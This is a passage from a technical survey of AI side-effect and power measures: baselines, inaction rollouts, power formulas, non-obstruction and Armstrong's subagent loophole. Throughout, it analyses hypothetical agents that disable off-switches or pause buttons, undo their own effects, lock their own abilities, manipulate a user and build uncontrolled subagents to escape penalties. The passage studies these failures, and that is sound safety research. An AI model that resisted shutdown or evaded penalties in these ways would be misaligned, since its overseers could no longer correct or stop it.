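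This explains why the version of AUP without planning failed the off-switch test. Its learning rule assumes the agent will take the best available action at every later step, so the values it learns measure how well the agent could do by acting optimally from the next step on. More training makes these estimates more accurate but doesn't change what they measure. Turner and colleagues found that this agent left the switch alone only when λ was above 1, at which point it had nothing to gain from reaching its goal.

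### Delaying the takeover with inaction rollouts

An *inaction rollout* is a simulation in which the AI does nothing for a number of steps. To judge an action, the program simulates the action followed by idling, then simulates idling from the start. It compares the Q-values only at the end of each simulation. In the off-switch example, the AI is still on at the end of the first simulation and off at the end of the second, so the penalty is about 250. If the scale stays at 249, disabling the switch now reduces the AI's reward by 0.67, which is more than it can gain by going on to its goal.

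The planning agents in the 2019 experiments idled until step 9. Turner and colleagues report that the exact length made no difference as long as the simulation covered the relevant events. But if the shutdown came at step 12, a hypothetical agent that took over at step 9 could still prevent it, and the original problem would return.

Krakovna and colleagues avoid choosing a single moment by averaging over all of them:

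rollout value = (1 − γ) × (V₀ + γV₁ + γ²V₂ + …),

where V₀ is the optimal value immediately after the step under comparison, V₁ the value after one more idle step, and so on. The hypothetical agent in effect has a 1 − γ chance of taking over at each step, which is also how the future-task reward times the arrival of the next task. The table applies the different rules to the off-switch.

| When the hypothetical agent takes over | Value if the AI disables the switch | Value if it does nothing | Penalty |
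|---|---|---|---|
| After one step, as published | 250 | 249 | 1 |
| After the scheduled shutdown | 250 | 0 | 250 |
| At a random time, with a 1 − γ chance per step | 250 | 1 | 249 |

When the takeover time is random, the hypothetical agent can save itself only if it takes over immediately, which has a probability of 0.004. Krakovna and colleagues did not test the average on the off-switch environment because that environment is not deterministic, and their program for computing the average assumed one that was.

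In *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, the takeover corresponds to a real event, the AI learning its true objective after some time t. This suggests basing the delay on an estimate of how long a person would need to notice a problem and step in. If a robot acts ten times a second and its owner needs a minute to react, the simulation should idle for about 600 steps.

Long rollouts have problems too, because the program needs a model of how the world changes while the AI idles, and simulating an idle AI may be a poor guide to what an action would lead to. Lindner and colleagues point out that an AI considering a jump can't plan its landing, because in the simulation it does nothing after take-off. They suggest letting the simulated AI continue with its current policy. It could then land, but each action would also be penalized for whatever the AI did afterwards.

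### One vase, three baselines

Researchers have mainly considered three baselines. The *starting-state baseline* is the state of the world when the AI began. The *inaction baseline* is the state the world would be in now if the AI had never acted. The *stepwise inaction baseline* is the state that would have followed if the AI had done nothing instead of taking its latest action.

Suppose a vase on a conveyor belt will fall off and break at step 5 of a 20-step run unless the AI lifts it off, which earns a reward of 1. If the AI puts the vase back after collecting the reward, the vase breaks at step 8. The only auxiliary goal is worth 1 while the vase is intact and 0 after it breaks. At each step, the AI loses 0.1 times any difference from the baseline. The table gives undiscounted totals, using rollouts for the stepwise baseline.

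| What the AI does | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −1.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Lifts the vase off and leaves it | 1.0 | −0.6 | 0.9 |
| Lifts it off, then puts it back | −0.3 | 0.7 | 0.8 |

With the starting-state baseline, the AI saves the vase, but it would do so even without a task because it is penalized for every change to the world. This baseline therefore creates an interference incentive. Turner and colleagues note that even the moving hands of a clock can incur a penalty.

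Krakovna and colleagues tested this in their sushi environment, where the agent could reach its goal equally quickly whether or not it touched the dish. They scored agents from 0 for interfering to 1 for the best behaviour. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8, but agents penalised using the starting-state baseline with either relative reachability or attainable utility scored 0.

The evidence on off-switches is less clear. In Turner and colleagues' tests, the agent disabled the switch under the starting-state version of AUP, but it didn't under any of the starting-state penalties that Krakovna and colleagues tried. They thought this was probably because disabling the switch is irreversible. But a shutdown is also a large departure from a starting state in which the AI was on, so a designer shouldn't rely on this result.

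Agents with the inaction baseline left the sushi alone, but this baseline fails when the AI's task is to change what would have happened. Once the AI has saved the vase, it receives a penalty of 0.1 at every step for the difference from a history in which the vase is broken, so its best plan is to collect the reward and then destroy the vase. Krakovna and colleagues call this *offsetting*, undoing one's own effects to return to the baseline.

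In their vase experiment, every inaction-baseline penalty that counted both gains and losses led to offsetting. Relative reachability, which counts only losses, also led to offsetting when the researchers discounted delays, because after saving the vase the AI needs a few more steps to reach states in which the vase is broken. Without discounting, relative reachability did not penalize taking the vase off the belt, because the AI could always put it back, and the AI left the vase safe.

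Offsetting may become more dangerous the longer an AI has been running. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, warn that people make decisions based on changes the AI made long ago, so reversing those changes could cause severe harm. For example, an AI might remove a ramp it built last year that a wheelchair user now depends on.

The stepwise baseline penalizes the rescue once and then treats the saved vase as normal. Every stepwise penalty did well in the vase experiment. Tong and colleagues chose this baseline for their rescue gridworld because it penalizes each effect only once and does not penalize doing nothing.

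Turner and colleagues interpret each of the three baselines as an assumption about what keeps the world suited to the correct objective. The starting state is a good reference if someone has already arranged the world well. The inaction baseline relies on processes already under way when the AI arrived. The stepwise baseline also relies on people and other processes responding to what the AI does. This last assumption seems reasonable when people are watching and able to respond, but less so if the AI works alone overnight.

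### The open door

The stepwise baseline can miss harm that occurs some time after the action that caused it. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, an AI drops a vase from a high-rise building. By the time the vase hits the ground, the baseline already includes a broken vase.

A penalty based on optimal values would catch this case. Nobody can save the vase in mid-air, so the value of any goal that needs it falls as soon as the AI lets go. But the penalty misses harm that the hypothetical agent could still prevent. If the AI puts a vase on a conveyor belt, the penalty assumes that the hypothetical agent takes over and lifts it off, so the attainable values barely change. The real AI then walks away, which incurs no penalty because the vase would also break if the AI stood still. This is the same mistake as with the off-switch, and inaction rollouts correct it by simulating the vase's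 journey to the end of the belt.

Krakovna and colleagues give an example in which rollouts are still not enough. An AI has to open the door to leave the house and go to the store. Unless it closes the door behind it, the wind will knock over a vase inside.

When the AI opens the door, the rollout correctly predicts a broken vase, and the AI incurs the penalty. Once it is outside, doing nothing also leads to a broken vase. Walking to the store therefore adds no penalty, and closing the door doesn't remove the earlier one. The table counts 1 each time an action changes whether the vase breaks, and ignores small effects of discounting.

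| Penalty | AI leaves the door open | AI closes the door |
|---|---|---|
| Stepwise with rollouts, losses only | 1 | 1 |
| Stepwise with rollouts, gains and losses | 1 | 2 |
| Inaction baseline, on arrival at the store | 1 | 0 |

Krakovna and colleagues conclude that the stepwise baseline gives the AI no reason to close the door. If the penalty covers gains as well as losses, as AUP's does, the AI also has a reason to let the vase break, because saving it counts as a second change.

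The same structure can lead to deaths. A self-driving car has to accelerate to reach its destination, and after that its default is to keep rolling. If a pedestrian is at a red light further on, the rollout adds a penalty for the collision when the car accelerates, whether or not it later brakes. When the car reaches the light, driving on adds no further penalty.

### When should the AI undo its own effects?

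Closing the door and putting the vase back on the belt are both forms of offsetting. Krakovna and colleagues argue that the AI should undo the unwanted effects of opening the door, because that was only a means of getting to the store, but should not undo saving the vase, because that was the purpose of the task.

Neither inaction baseline makes this distinction. The stepwise version removes all reasons for offsetting, including the reason to clean up delayed harm, while the version that starts from the beginning keeps them. Krakovna and colleagues recommend starting from the beginning, which their proof about interference also requires, and using the task reward to protect the result. The designer would reward the AI for every step on which the vase is safe, not just for rescuing it. In the conveyor-belt example, a reward of 1 per step outweighs the penalty of 0.1 per step, so the AI leaves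 the rescued vase alone.

Lindner and colleagues raise three objections. First, a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the AI accept other damage for the sake of the rewarded state. Second, many tasks have no finished state to reward, because the AI earns its reward gradually. Third, an AI that continues to earn reward after finishing its work has a reason to resist being turned off. The third objection is especially awkward for a safety measure, because an AI rewarded only once, at the moment of rescue, would have much less to lose from a shutdown.

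Another option is to restart the inaction baseline whenever the AI receives a task reward. This works in both examples. The AI receives its reward when it lifts the vase off the belt, so the new baseline contains a safe vase and the AI is penalized for putting it back. On the way to the store, the AI receives no reward until it arrives, so the baseline still has the door closed. But designers often add small rewards for progress to speed up learning. A reward for opening the door would restart the baseline with the door open, and the AI would again leave it open.

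Lindner and colleagues would prefer to draw the distinction directly, which they suggest as a direction for research. With a causal graph of the task, which this approach requires, a program could identify all the effects of reaching the goal and forbid the AI to undo them, while allowing it to undo anything else. The researchers leave open how to extend the approach to tasks without a clear goal state.

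### An AI that restricts its own future choices

Penalties on attainable utility can also give an AI a reason to limit its later abilities, even ones it never intended to use. Suppose a robot's route begins 7 steps from a charger, passes within 1 step of it and ends 7 steps away. Reaching the charger is the only auxiliary goal, and γ is 0.9. With the stepwise baseline and no scaling, the penalties over the trip total 0.76.

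Now suppose the robot can lock its own docking clamp for the next 100 steps without using up a step. The lock makes the charger almost worthless, so the robot loses 0.43 once. After that, it loses nothing by moving around, because it could reach the charger from anywhere on the route by the time the lock opens. Locking the clamp therefore leaves the robot 0.33 better off, although it never planned to dock.

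This is a case of *time inconsistency*, in which an agent's present preferences conflict with its later ones. In a fixed environment, an agent with consistent preferences gains nothing by limiting its later options. This robot would pay up to 0.33 for a lock, so someone could charge it for a restriction that doesn't help with its task.

The objection applies to all three baselines, though it has circulated under the name of the stepwise baseline, which seems the obvious cause because it resets at every step. With the starting-state or inaction baseline, the robot is compared at every step with one that is still 7 steps from the charger, and the penalties for the trip add up to 2.27. If the robot first imposes a rule on itself that it must book the charger 7 steps ahead, the charger is always 7 steps away in practice, and the total penalty falls to 0.

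This happens because the penalty depends on the best use the AI could make of its own future actions. A penalty that only counted broken vases would give the AI no reason to lock anything. Penalising only losses against a fixed baseline would also remove the incentive in this example, since a lock can't increase what the robot could achieve. But such penalties leave the AI free to disable its off-switch.

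The designer can formally remove the inconsistency by including the lock in the description of the state. The AI then consistently prefers states in which its clamp is locked, so it still locks the clamp.

Another reply is that self-restriction may sometimes be welcome, because an AI that gave up its general abilities and kept only the narrow ones its task requires could be less dangerous. But AUP is meant to keep the AI useful for a corrected objective, and an AI that has disabled its own equipment may not be useful for that objective.

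The incentive is stronger for longer tasks. In the earlier storeroom example, the penalty was 0.007 for an ordinary step and would be 0.67 for losing every auxiliary ability at once. Disabling them all would therefore be worthwhile only if it saved the AI the penalties for about 100 ordinary steps. A robot that fetches one box would have little reason to do this, but one that works all day might.

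### Matching the baseline to the task

The starting-state baseline is adequate if the AI is the only source of change, as it might be in an empty warehouse. There are no other changes for the AI to prevent, and cleaning up after itself brings the environment closer to the baseline. If people or other machines are involved, one of the inaction baselines is safer.

For short tasks with a clear end, the inaction baseline from the beginning has the advantage of giving the AI a reason to close the door. The program must track how long the AI has been running, because the comparison state changes with time. For an AI that runs for months, the stepwise baseline with rollouts avoids the risk that the AI will try to undo old changes, though the AI may leave doors open.

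Naiff and Goel describe a compromise in which the AI chooses a plan for a fixed number of steps and compares it with doing nothing over the same period. With a window of 20 steps, the AI incurs a penalty for the vase if its plan leaves the door open, but not if the plan includes closing it. Changes from earlier windows become part of the baseline for later ones. The AI may still undo its own task within a window, and it ignores harm that occurs after the window ends. A designer can choose the window's length based on how soon the AI's mistakes usually cause damage and how soon people start to rely on its work.

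Comparisons over longer periods are also less reliable, because small differences grow. Lindner and colleagues note that in a chaotic environment, almost any action leads to a state very different from the baseline, so the penalty can't be used to distinguish real damage from noise, whatever the value of λ. They suggest comparing the probabilities of outcomes, averaged over disturbances the AI didn't cause, rather than two particular histories. As of 2021, they knew of no working method based on this idea.

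None of these choices helps if doing nothing is dangerous, as it is for a self-driving car. Krakovna and colleagues observe that the AI would incur no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the car would crash if the AI did nothing. Going back to the beginning doesn't help if the AI took over from a human driver while the car was moving.

A designer could replace the no-op with a request for help. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes a proposal by Vanessa Kosoy for a setting in which the AI can hand each decision to a human. The reference point is the expected performance of an AI that always does so. Kosoy's proposal concerns performance, but the same hypothetical AI could also provide a baseline for side effects. For the car, the baseline would be the journey with the human still driving, so the penalty would depend on how well the designer's model predicts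 that person's driving.

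## Choosing how capable the hypothetical agent is

Even if a hypothetical agent knows no more than a real person and takes over at the right moment, it may be far better at finding plans. Optimal value assumes the best possible plan, however hard it would be to find, so an objective based on optimal value does not reward an AI for making things easier. If the AI replaces a one-page form with a 400-page one, a person may give up, but an optimal agent would complete either form without a mistake.

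### Power as average optimal value

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. They start from the optimal value of a state, averaged over many reward functions, and correct two faults in it. The average includes the reward for the present state, which the agent can no longer influence, and it usually grows without limit as γ approaches 1. The corrected measure is

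POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V*_R(s) − R(s)],

where the average runs over the reward functions R. It works out as a kind of average reward per step, starting from the next step.

Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A person in a hall must enter one of four rooms and can then stay there for good. They pick the room with the highest reward, which is 0.8 on average, so their power is 0.8. Their power falls to 0.75 if someone locks one room, and to 0.5 if only one room is left. A dead agent's power is also 0.5, the average reward of the one state it will ever occupy, so only differences in power are meaningful.

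The score also depends on the distribution of goals. Turner and colleagues point out that if the only goal in the distribution is to be in a dead end, the dead end has the most power. An audience member made a similar objection at the June 2020 talk. TurnTrout replied that in a finite world one can give every state an independent random reward, which requires little knowledge of what goals are reasonable, but had no equally natural choice for the infinite case.

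Calculating your power from an optimal policy can give the wrong answer whatever goals you choose. Suppose a dozen soldiers are about to shoot you. If you survive, you can reach 1,000 places and stay in any of them, and γ is so close to 1 that delays hardly matter. An optimal policy finds the twitches that stop the soldiers, so your power is about 0.999, as if they weren't there. If you can't find the twitches, you die and the figure should be about 0.5.

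Limiting what the hypothetical agent knows doesn't fully solve this. A neurologist who knew every relevant fact about brains might still be unable to work out which twitches to make, but an agent that plans optimally from the same facts would work it out at once.

### What could a human-level learner achieve?

TurnTrout's alternative was to ask how well a human-level learning algorithm would do, averaged over many goals. In symbols,

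power relative to A = average of V_R^A(R)(s),

where A(R) is the policy that algorithm A produces for the goal R, and V is the value of following that policy. If A is about as capable as a human and has a one-in-a-million chance of hitting on the right twitches, your power in front of the soldiers is about 0.5000005 on the same scale. It rises if someone teaches you the twitches, whereas the optimal score stays where it was.

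The SafeLife experiments used something like this by accident, since their network estimated what a moderately skilled player could achieve, although nobody had chosen that level of skill to represent a person.

The measure still doesn't specify which plans a human-level algorithm could find. Ben Pace raised this question at TurnTrout's talk and had the same worry about AIs, which might become able to find a way of taking control that they couldn't find before.

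One suggestion is to stop the algorithm's search after a certain time, but this models people poorly. A program that may examine a million positions can solve any Rubik's cube within five turns of the solution, but a well-scrambled cube is usually 17 or 18 turns away. A child who has memorised a method can solve any cube in about a hundred turns while hardly looking ahead, so the limit underestimates the child's ability. Raising it until the program can solve every cube by brute force would imply that the child could find plans in other settings that no human could find.

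A comment under TurnTrout's talk proposes basing penalties on the AI's own abilities on how well the AI expects that it would itself do at other goals, rather than how well a perfect maximiser would do in its place. If the AI took one step towards a button that grants unlimited power, it would expect to take the next step too, so the first step would already carry a large penalty. But the comment notes that if the first step also leads towards the AI's task, the AI can expect the penalty to stop it from going on to the button, and the first step then looks harmless.

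Turner later conceded more. In an online debate about whether AIs will seek power, a critic had argued that thinking about optimal policies at all was misguided. For example, the optimal policy for a human would probably involve being born with vast amounts of information, which doesn't help predict what humans do. Turner disagreed at the time, arguing that optimal behaviour is easier to analyse and is a sensible first step. In a note added afterwards, Turner wrote that the critic had been right and that not listening had been a serious error. Turner still thought the theorems were interesting, but as statements about goals an AI might use internally when it plans.

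That debate was about predicting the behaviour of trained AIs, not measuring a person's power, and an unrealistic standard can still make a useful measure. For example, in the gridworlds, penalties based on optimal values stopped the agent from wedging crates in corners. But the critic's point applies more strongly to a measure of human power, because the gap between a person and an optimal agent is much of what the measure is supposed to detect.

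### Replacing the best plan with a forecast

In August 2026, Heitzig and Potham published a measure based on a model of what people do when they have a given goal, including the mistakes they make, rather than on which plans they could find.

A goal g is a set of states, such as all the states in which the person is in the kitchen. The person's *goal attainment* is

C_g(s) = 1 if g is already true in s, and otherwise γ × E[C_g(s′)],

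or 0 if the run ends before g comes true. The equation resembles the one for V*, but an average E stands where V* has a maximum. The average covers the modelled actions of a person who wants g, the actions of other people, whose goals could be anything, and the robot's own policy. C is thus the probability that the person gets what they want, discounted for delay. The robot calculates it for every possible goal.

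Heitzig and Potham derive their formulas from axioms. For C the axioms leave several possibilities open, and they say frankly that they picked the simplest. The person's *individual power*, in bits, is

I(s) = log2 Σ C_g(s)^ζ,

where the sum runs over all goals. Someone who can reliably reach any one of k goals has log2 k bits, so the person in the hall with four rooms has 2.

The exponent ζ has to be above 1 so that reliable options count for more than unreliable ones. Two certain options and four options that each work half the time have the same total attainment, 2. With ζ = 2, the certain options still sum to 2, but the others sum to 4 × 0.5² = 1. Raising C to a power, rather than using another curve, follows from a further axiom, that delaying every goal equally shouldn't change which of two situations gives a person more power.

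The argument for setting ζ to exactly 2 relies on symmetry. A person who fully controls which of k outcomes occurs has log2 k bits. If chance picks the outcome whatever the person does, the formula gives (1 − ζ) log2 k. Heitzig and Potham think this second value should be the negative of the first, −log2 k, which requires ζ = 2.

This choice has a drawback. Suppose a person presses the right one of two drink buttons with probability p. Their power is log2(2p²), which is negative when p is below 0.707. A robot that serves tea to everyone gives them a power of 0 bits, since one goal is then certain to be met and the other is impossible. The robot therefore scores higher by taking the choice away from anyone who gets it wrong more than 29% of the time. With the unlabelled tea and coffee buttons, for example, making one of the drinks without being asked scores higher than waiting for a random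 press, although labelling the buttons scores higher still.

### How long should the menu be?

Suppose a robot decides how many dishes, k, to put on a menu. It models people as Heitzig and Potham do in their example, where the better an option is for a person, the more likely they are to choose it. Here the person is 10 times as likely to order the dish they want as any particular other dish, so they order the dish they want with probability 10/(10 + k − 1). The table compares the resulting power, in bits, with empowerment.

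| Dishes | Chance of ordering the right one | Empowerment | Power with ζ = 1 | Power with ζ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 91% | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| 4 | 77% | 2.00 | 1.62 | 1.24 |
| 9 | 56% | 3.17 | 2.32 | 1.47 |
| 20 | 34% | 4.32 | 2.79 | 1.25 |
| 100 | 9% | 6.64 | 3.20 | −0.25 |

A robot that maximises empowerment keeps adding dishes to the menu forever. A robot that uses ζ = 1 does too, though it gains less from each new dish. With ζ = 2, the best menu has nine dishes. In general, the best number of dishes is about (r − 1)/(ζ − 1), where r is how many times more likely the right dish is than any particular wrong one.

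Nine dishes may be too many, since this person gets the wrong dinner 44% of the time. A more careful person wouldn't fare better, because the robot would offer a longer menu. With ζ = 2, the chance of a correct order from the best menu is always only a little above one half. A higher ζ would raise that chance but lose the symmetry that singled out 2. The error model is also crude, because it treats every wrong dish as equally likely to be ordered, although few people who want soup order cake by mistake.

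Heitzig and Potham prove that, for a fully rational person who makes a single choice, power with ζ = 1 is at least as large as empowerment. The earlier example of two doors that each lead to the wrong room one time in ten gives 0.85 bits of power and 0.53 bits of empowerment. The inequality no longer holds once the model includes human mistakes. Power is lower than empowerment in every row of the table, because empowerment depends on what the menu makes possible, while power depends on whether the person gets the dish.

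### Adding up people and years

To combine the power of several people, Heitzig and Potham use

P(s) = −log2 Σ 2^(−ξ I_h(s)),

where the sum runs over the people h and ξ is a positive number. Each person's term shrinks as their power grows, so the people with the least power dominate the total. Someone with unlimited power adds nothing to the sum.

With ξ = 1 and two people who have 1 bit each, P is 0. If the robot removes one person's only bit, P falls below 0 however much power the other gains. This protection weakens as the group grows. Among three people with 1 bit each, removing one person's only bit raises P if the other two end up with more than 2 bits each. Heitzig and Potham prove that no gain in power can make up for this loss when at most 2^ξ − 1 people gain. To protect one person against gains for a million others, ξ would have to be about 20.

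The robot's final score adds up the shortfalls in P over time, discounting later ones, and averages over possible outcomes in a way that can penalise uncertainty. The robot favours actions with higher scores but doesn't always take the best one. Heitzig and Potham prefer this rule because the measure almost certainly misses some aspects of power, and full maximisation might push those aspects to an undesirable extreme.

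### What the robot would do

A robot with this objective sometimes asks people to confirm an order. Suppose a person presses the wrong one of two buttons 10% of the time, and γ = 0.99. If the robot obeys at once, goal attainment is 0.891. Asking for one confirmation raises it to 0.964, because a single slip no longer leads to the wrong result. Asking for a second lowers it to 0.958 because of the delay, so one confirmation is best. In the 2025 version, Heitzig and Potham had the robot ask twice because their calculation left out the delay in the final, successful round. A robot that maximised empowerment would have no reason to ask.

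The robot also tends to follow social norms. If its model predicts that people drive on the right, driving on the left would cause collisions and reduce people's power. The robot splits resources equally when they translate into power at a steady or diminishing rate.

The robot is much more cautious with anything that could harm people permanently. Heitzig and Potham considered a pill that puts a person into an irreversible coma. Owning the pill gives the person a little more power, because being in a coma is one more goal they can attain. If the person can otherwise attain the equivalent of 100 goals, and γ = 0.99, the robot hands over the pill only if the chance of their taking it at any step is below about one in a million.

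The 2026 model gives a less reassuring result for off-switches. The person can pause or destroy the robot, and the robot can disable either button. It usually disables the destroy button, because being destroyed would permanently end its help. It leaves the pause button working unless the person would use it often or lose a great deal during a pause. In a numerical example, the person has 100 units of power with the robot's help and 90 without it, and the robot leaves the pause button working only if the person would keep it paused less than about 9% of the time.

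Heitzig and Potham describe those units as bits, but in their algebra they use them as numbers of goals, as they did explicitly in the 2025 version. The difference matters because a gap of 10 bits means about a thousand times as many goals. If the figures were bits, the robot's objective with ξ = 1 and no extra aversion to uneven power over time would lead it to disable the pause button once people used it in more than about one step in a thousand.

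These results are about small models. The only simulation is the 2025 gridworld in which the robot fetched a key and opened a door. Heitzig and Potham first trained a model of the person, with every open cell as a possible goal. They then trained the robot alongside a simulated person who behaved as that model predicted, so the robot's model of the person was correct by construction. A robot scored on what an optimal person could do would have had the same reason to open the door, so the experiment doesn't test what distinguishes this measure.

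Forecasting imperfect people also raises a technical problem that does not arise with optimal value. How well a person chooses now depends on how much they expect to gain, which depends on how well they will choose later. Heitzig and Potham give an example with just two states that has up to three self-consistent forecasts. In the pessimistic one, the person expects to gain little from the better action and so takes it less often, which makes the forecast correct. The 2026 paper avoids this problem by assuming that the world never returns to an earlier state.

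### Comparing people's prospects with the AI on and off

Turner proposed another way to bring realistic people into the comparison in 2020. An AI is *non-obstructive* for a set of goals if, for every goal g in the set,

V_g(AI on) ≥ V_g(AI off).

Here V_g is what the person would achieve by acting as they really would if g were their goal. If the person can't find the twitches that would stop the soldiers, those twitches don't count on either side.

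Because the condition applies to each goal separately, gains on one goal can't make up for losses on another. Suppose a robot bricks up the kitchen and opens two cupboards. Under Heitzig and Potham's measure, the person in the hall goes from 2 bits to 2.32, which counts as an improvement. Non-obstruction rules this out, since anyone who wants the kitchen is worse off. No AI could meet the condition for every conceivable goal, because one such goal is that nobody ever switches on an AI. The designer therefore still has to decide which goals belong in the set.

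*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) turns the idea into a formal condition on AIs that can receive a shutdown request. The paper's example is a chatbot that can influence what its user asks for. One version manipulates the user into asking for the opposite of what they want, and then does the opposite of what they ask. The bot shuts down when it should, so a user who cares only about that is satisfied. But a user whose goal is that the bot obeys them gets −1, compared with 0 if the bot had shut down, so the bot obstructs that goal.

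Carey and Everitt call a person *vigilant* if they ask for a shutdown whenever, given what they know, carrying on would be worse than stopping. The main theorem covers every change in a person's values and behaviour that leaves their vigilance intact. An AI is non-obstructive across all those changes exactly when it obeys shutdown requests and ensures that the person is vigilant, so the guarantee no longer holds if the person stops paying attention.

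Their version also has a loophole, because it compares the running AI with the same AI after a shutdown. Suppose a person would succeed at some goal 60% of the time if they had never had an AI. The AI takes over so much of their work that they succeed 50% of the time with it and only 20% after shutting it down. The AI passes, since 50% is more than 20%. Carey and Everitt close the loophole by separately requiring that shutting down never leaves people worse off than a neutral level, and they suggest attainable utility preservation and future-task rewards as ways to encourage this. If "off" means that nobody ever switched the AI on, the 50% should be compared with 60%, and the AI fails.

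Non-obstruction is easier to use as a test than as an objective. An algorithm that enforced the formal conditions directly would need the person's true utility function, and as Carey and Everitt observe, a designer who had that function could tell the AI to maximise it instead.

### When the model of people is wrong

The menu example illustrates how a mistaken model can affect the robot's choice. Suppose people are 10 times as likely to order the dish they want as any particular other dish, but the robot assumes a different figure and picks the best menu according to its model.

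| Ratio the robot assumes | Dishes it offers | Power the robot calculates | Power people really have |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.17 | 0.72 |
| 10 | 9 | 1.47 | 1.47 |
| 100 | 99 | 4.66 | −0.24 |

A robot that underestimates how capable people are offers them too few options, and in the first row it makes the decision for them. If it overestimates them, it offers far too many options while calculating that it has done very well. Overestimating does more damage here and is harder to notice from the score. Having the robot choose probabilistically, with higher-scoring options more likely, doesn't help much. With the setting from the 2025 simulation, the robot in the last row would still be more than 300 times as likely to offer 99 dishes as nine.

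An objective based on optimal value is the extreme case of overrating. It sets the ratio to infinity, so it includes no penalty for long menus or confusing instructions.

Underrating what people can do by themselves can be more dangerous when the robot controls its own off-switch, because this gives the robot a reason to keep running. In the example with 100 and 90 units, a robot that expects to spend 5% of its time paused leaves the pause button alone. If the robot wrongly thinks people would have only 70 units without it, it disables the button.

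Heitzig and Potham would also let the model of a person's reliability vary with the situation, which gives the robot a reason to steer people towards situations where they choose well. For example, the robot might let someone sleep before a big decision. If the model wrongly assigns low reliability to people whenever they are angry, the robot might also keep them away from a justified argument.

Non-obstruction doesn't depend on any model if it describes what really happens, but checking it in advance requires estimating how well people would do with the AI on and without it. Underestimating them without the AI sets the bar too low. If they would succeed 60% of the time alone and the estimate is 30%, an AI that lowers their success rate to 40% passes. Overestimating them with the AI on is just as bad, for example by assuming they will notice a fault within a minute when they would take a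 day. Inflating both estimates by the same factor does no harm, which is an advantage over a measure that depends on the absolute success rate. But the two errors are unlikely to match, because a designer can observe how people manage today and can only guess how they will behave once the AI is on.

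## Choosing whose abilities the objective counts

Heitzig and Potham's measure and non-obstruction both need a model of people. Attainable utility preservation and the future-task reward don't, because they measure what the AI itself could do. Heitzig and Potham see this as a weakness, because such measures show which options an action closes off for the AI rather than for people.

The difference matters whenever an AI and a person have different bodies. For example, a household robot's only auxiliary goal might be to hold a bottle of medicine, with γ = 0.99. The robot can reach high shelves, but its owner can't. Either of them needs 10 steps to get the bottle if they can get it at all. The table shows penalties before scaling, without counting any change in distance.

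| What the robot does | Robot's value | Owner's value | Penalty on changes for the robot | Penalty on changes for the owner | Penalty on losses for the owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puts the bottle on a high shelf | stays at 0.904 | 0.904 to 0 | 0 | 0.904 | 0.904 |
| Brings it down from a high shelf | stays at 0.904 | 0 to 0.904 | 0 | 0.904 | 0 |
| Locks it in a box that only the owner can open | 0.904 to 0 | stays at 0.904 | 0.904 | 0 | 0 |

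AUP uses the robot's abilities, so it fails to penalise the harm in the first row and penalises a harmless act in the third. The AI's abilities are easier to model, and Turner thought that using them also gave better behaviour. An early critic of AUP agreed that penalising every change in what people can attain would be bad, because the AI would never help anyone. In the second row, such a penalty would penalise fetching the medicine as much as putting it out of reach.

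But the critic expected the stand-in to cause the same trouble, because the ordinary AUP penalty also discourages help more as the AI's abilities more closely resemble people's. Turner replied that people's approval matters because an AI that has been switched off can achieve nothing. An act that raises the chance of a shutdown by 10 percentage points therefore lowers all the AI's attainable utilities by about a tenth. At λ = 0.67, this adds a penalty of 0.067, roughly equal to that of ten ordinary steps in the storeroom example. Acts that people welcome don't incur this extra penalty.

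The critic accepted that approval helps but thought it covered only part of the problem. If an asteroid were approaching, the AI couldn't deflect it, even if it knew that everyone wanted it to. Approval also depends on what people notice, so a harmful act that nobody discovers doesn't make a shutdown more likely.

Penalising only people's losses of ability gives sensible results in all three rows. It could also protect the off-switch, if having the AI off is one of the goals people should stay able to achieve. But the designer then has to model people's bodies, knowledge and skill, and decide which people to include.

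### Work done by a separate system

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher who had designed other impact measures, found a more basic problem with using the AI's abilities. The value in the AUP formula is what one agent, A, would achieve if it dropped its task and pursued the auxiliary goal. If A builds or sets in motion a separate system, called a *subagent*, what the subagent could achieve affects the formula only where it changes what A could achieve.

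Armstrong's example is a gridworld with two buttons. A's task is to get a robot onto the blue one. Reaching the red one is the only auxiliary goal, and A incurs a penalty for becoming more able to reach it than if it had never acted. A starts 8 steps from the red button, so its value for that goal starts at γ^8, or 0.923 with γ = 0.99. The short route to the blue button passes beside the red one, where that value would be 0.99. If the penalty has enough weight, A takes a winding 28-turn route that never brings it closer than 8 steps to the red button.

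A subagent can go the short way in 9 turns. When the subagent is one step from pressing the red button, A is still 8 steps away and A's value is still γ^8, so the penalty is zero. The task is worth γ^28 = 0.755 if A walks and γ^9 = 0.914 if the subagent does, before discounting for the turns A spends building it. A gains from building a subagent whenever that takes fewer than 19 turns and incurs no penalty, and Armstrong argues that it often need not incur one.

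This works only if A gives up some control. If the subagent obeyed orders, A could get the red button pressed in one turn by asking, and A's value would rise to 0.99. So the formula does cover tools that A fully commands, but it also gives A a reason to prefer systems it can't redirect, which is awkward for a safety measure.

### Why gains and losses come out differently

A penalty on gains is meant to keep A from being able to do something. Once a subagent does the work, the rule only requires that nobody actually do it. For example, the subagent may stay next to the red button indefinitely, as long as it doesn't step on it.

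A penalty on losses is harder to avoid, because A escapes it only if the ability remains available to A. In another of Armstrong's layouts, A starts 15 steps from the red button and can build a mobile subagent only by giving away its own legs. If the subagent then ignores A, A's value falls from γ^15 = 0.860 to 0 and A incurs the penalty. If the subagent obeys A, A keeps its value, but only because it has kept the ability. The same applies to damage, since when a subagent breaks a vase, A can no longer reach any state in which the vase is intact, and A's value falls no matter who broke it.

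This assumes a comparison with what would have happened if A had never acted. The stepwise baseline is weaker because, once the subagent is running and A is idle, A is idle on both sides of the comparison, so the penalty is zero whatever the subagent does.

| What the penalty covers | Compared with never having acted | Compared with one idle step |
|---|---|---|
| Gains in A's ability | A can mostly avoid it | A can avoid it |
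| Losses in A's ability | It still applies | A can avoid it |

Inaction rollouts partly fix the problem in the right-hand column. When A considers starting the subagent, the rollout simulates an idle A and a running subagent, which is what would happen. The comparison then works much like the one in the middle column for as long as the rollout lasts.

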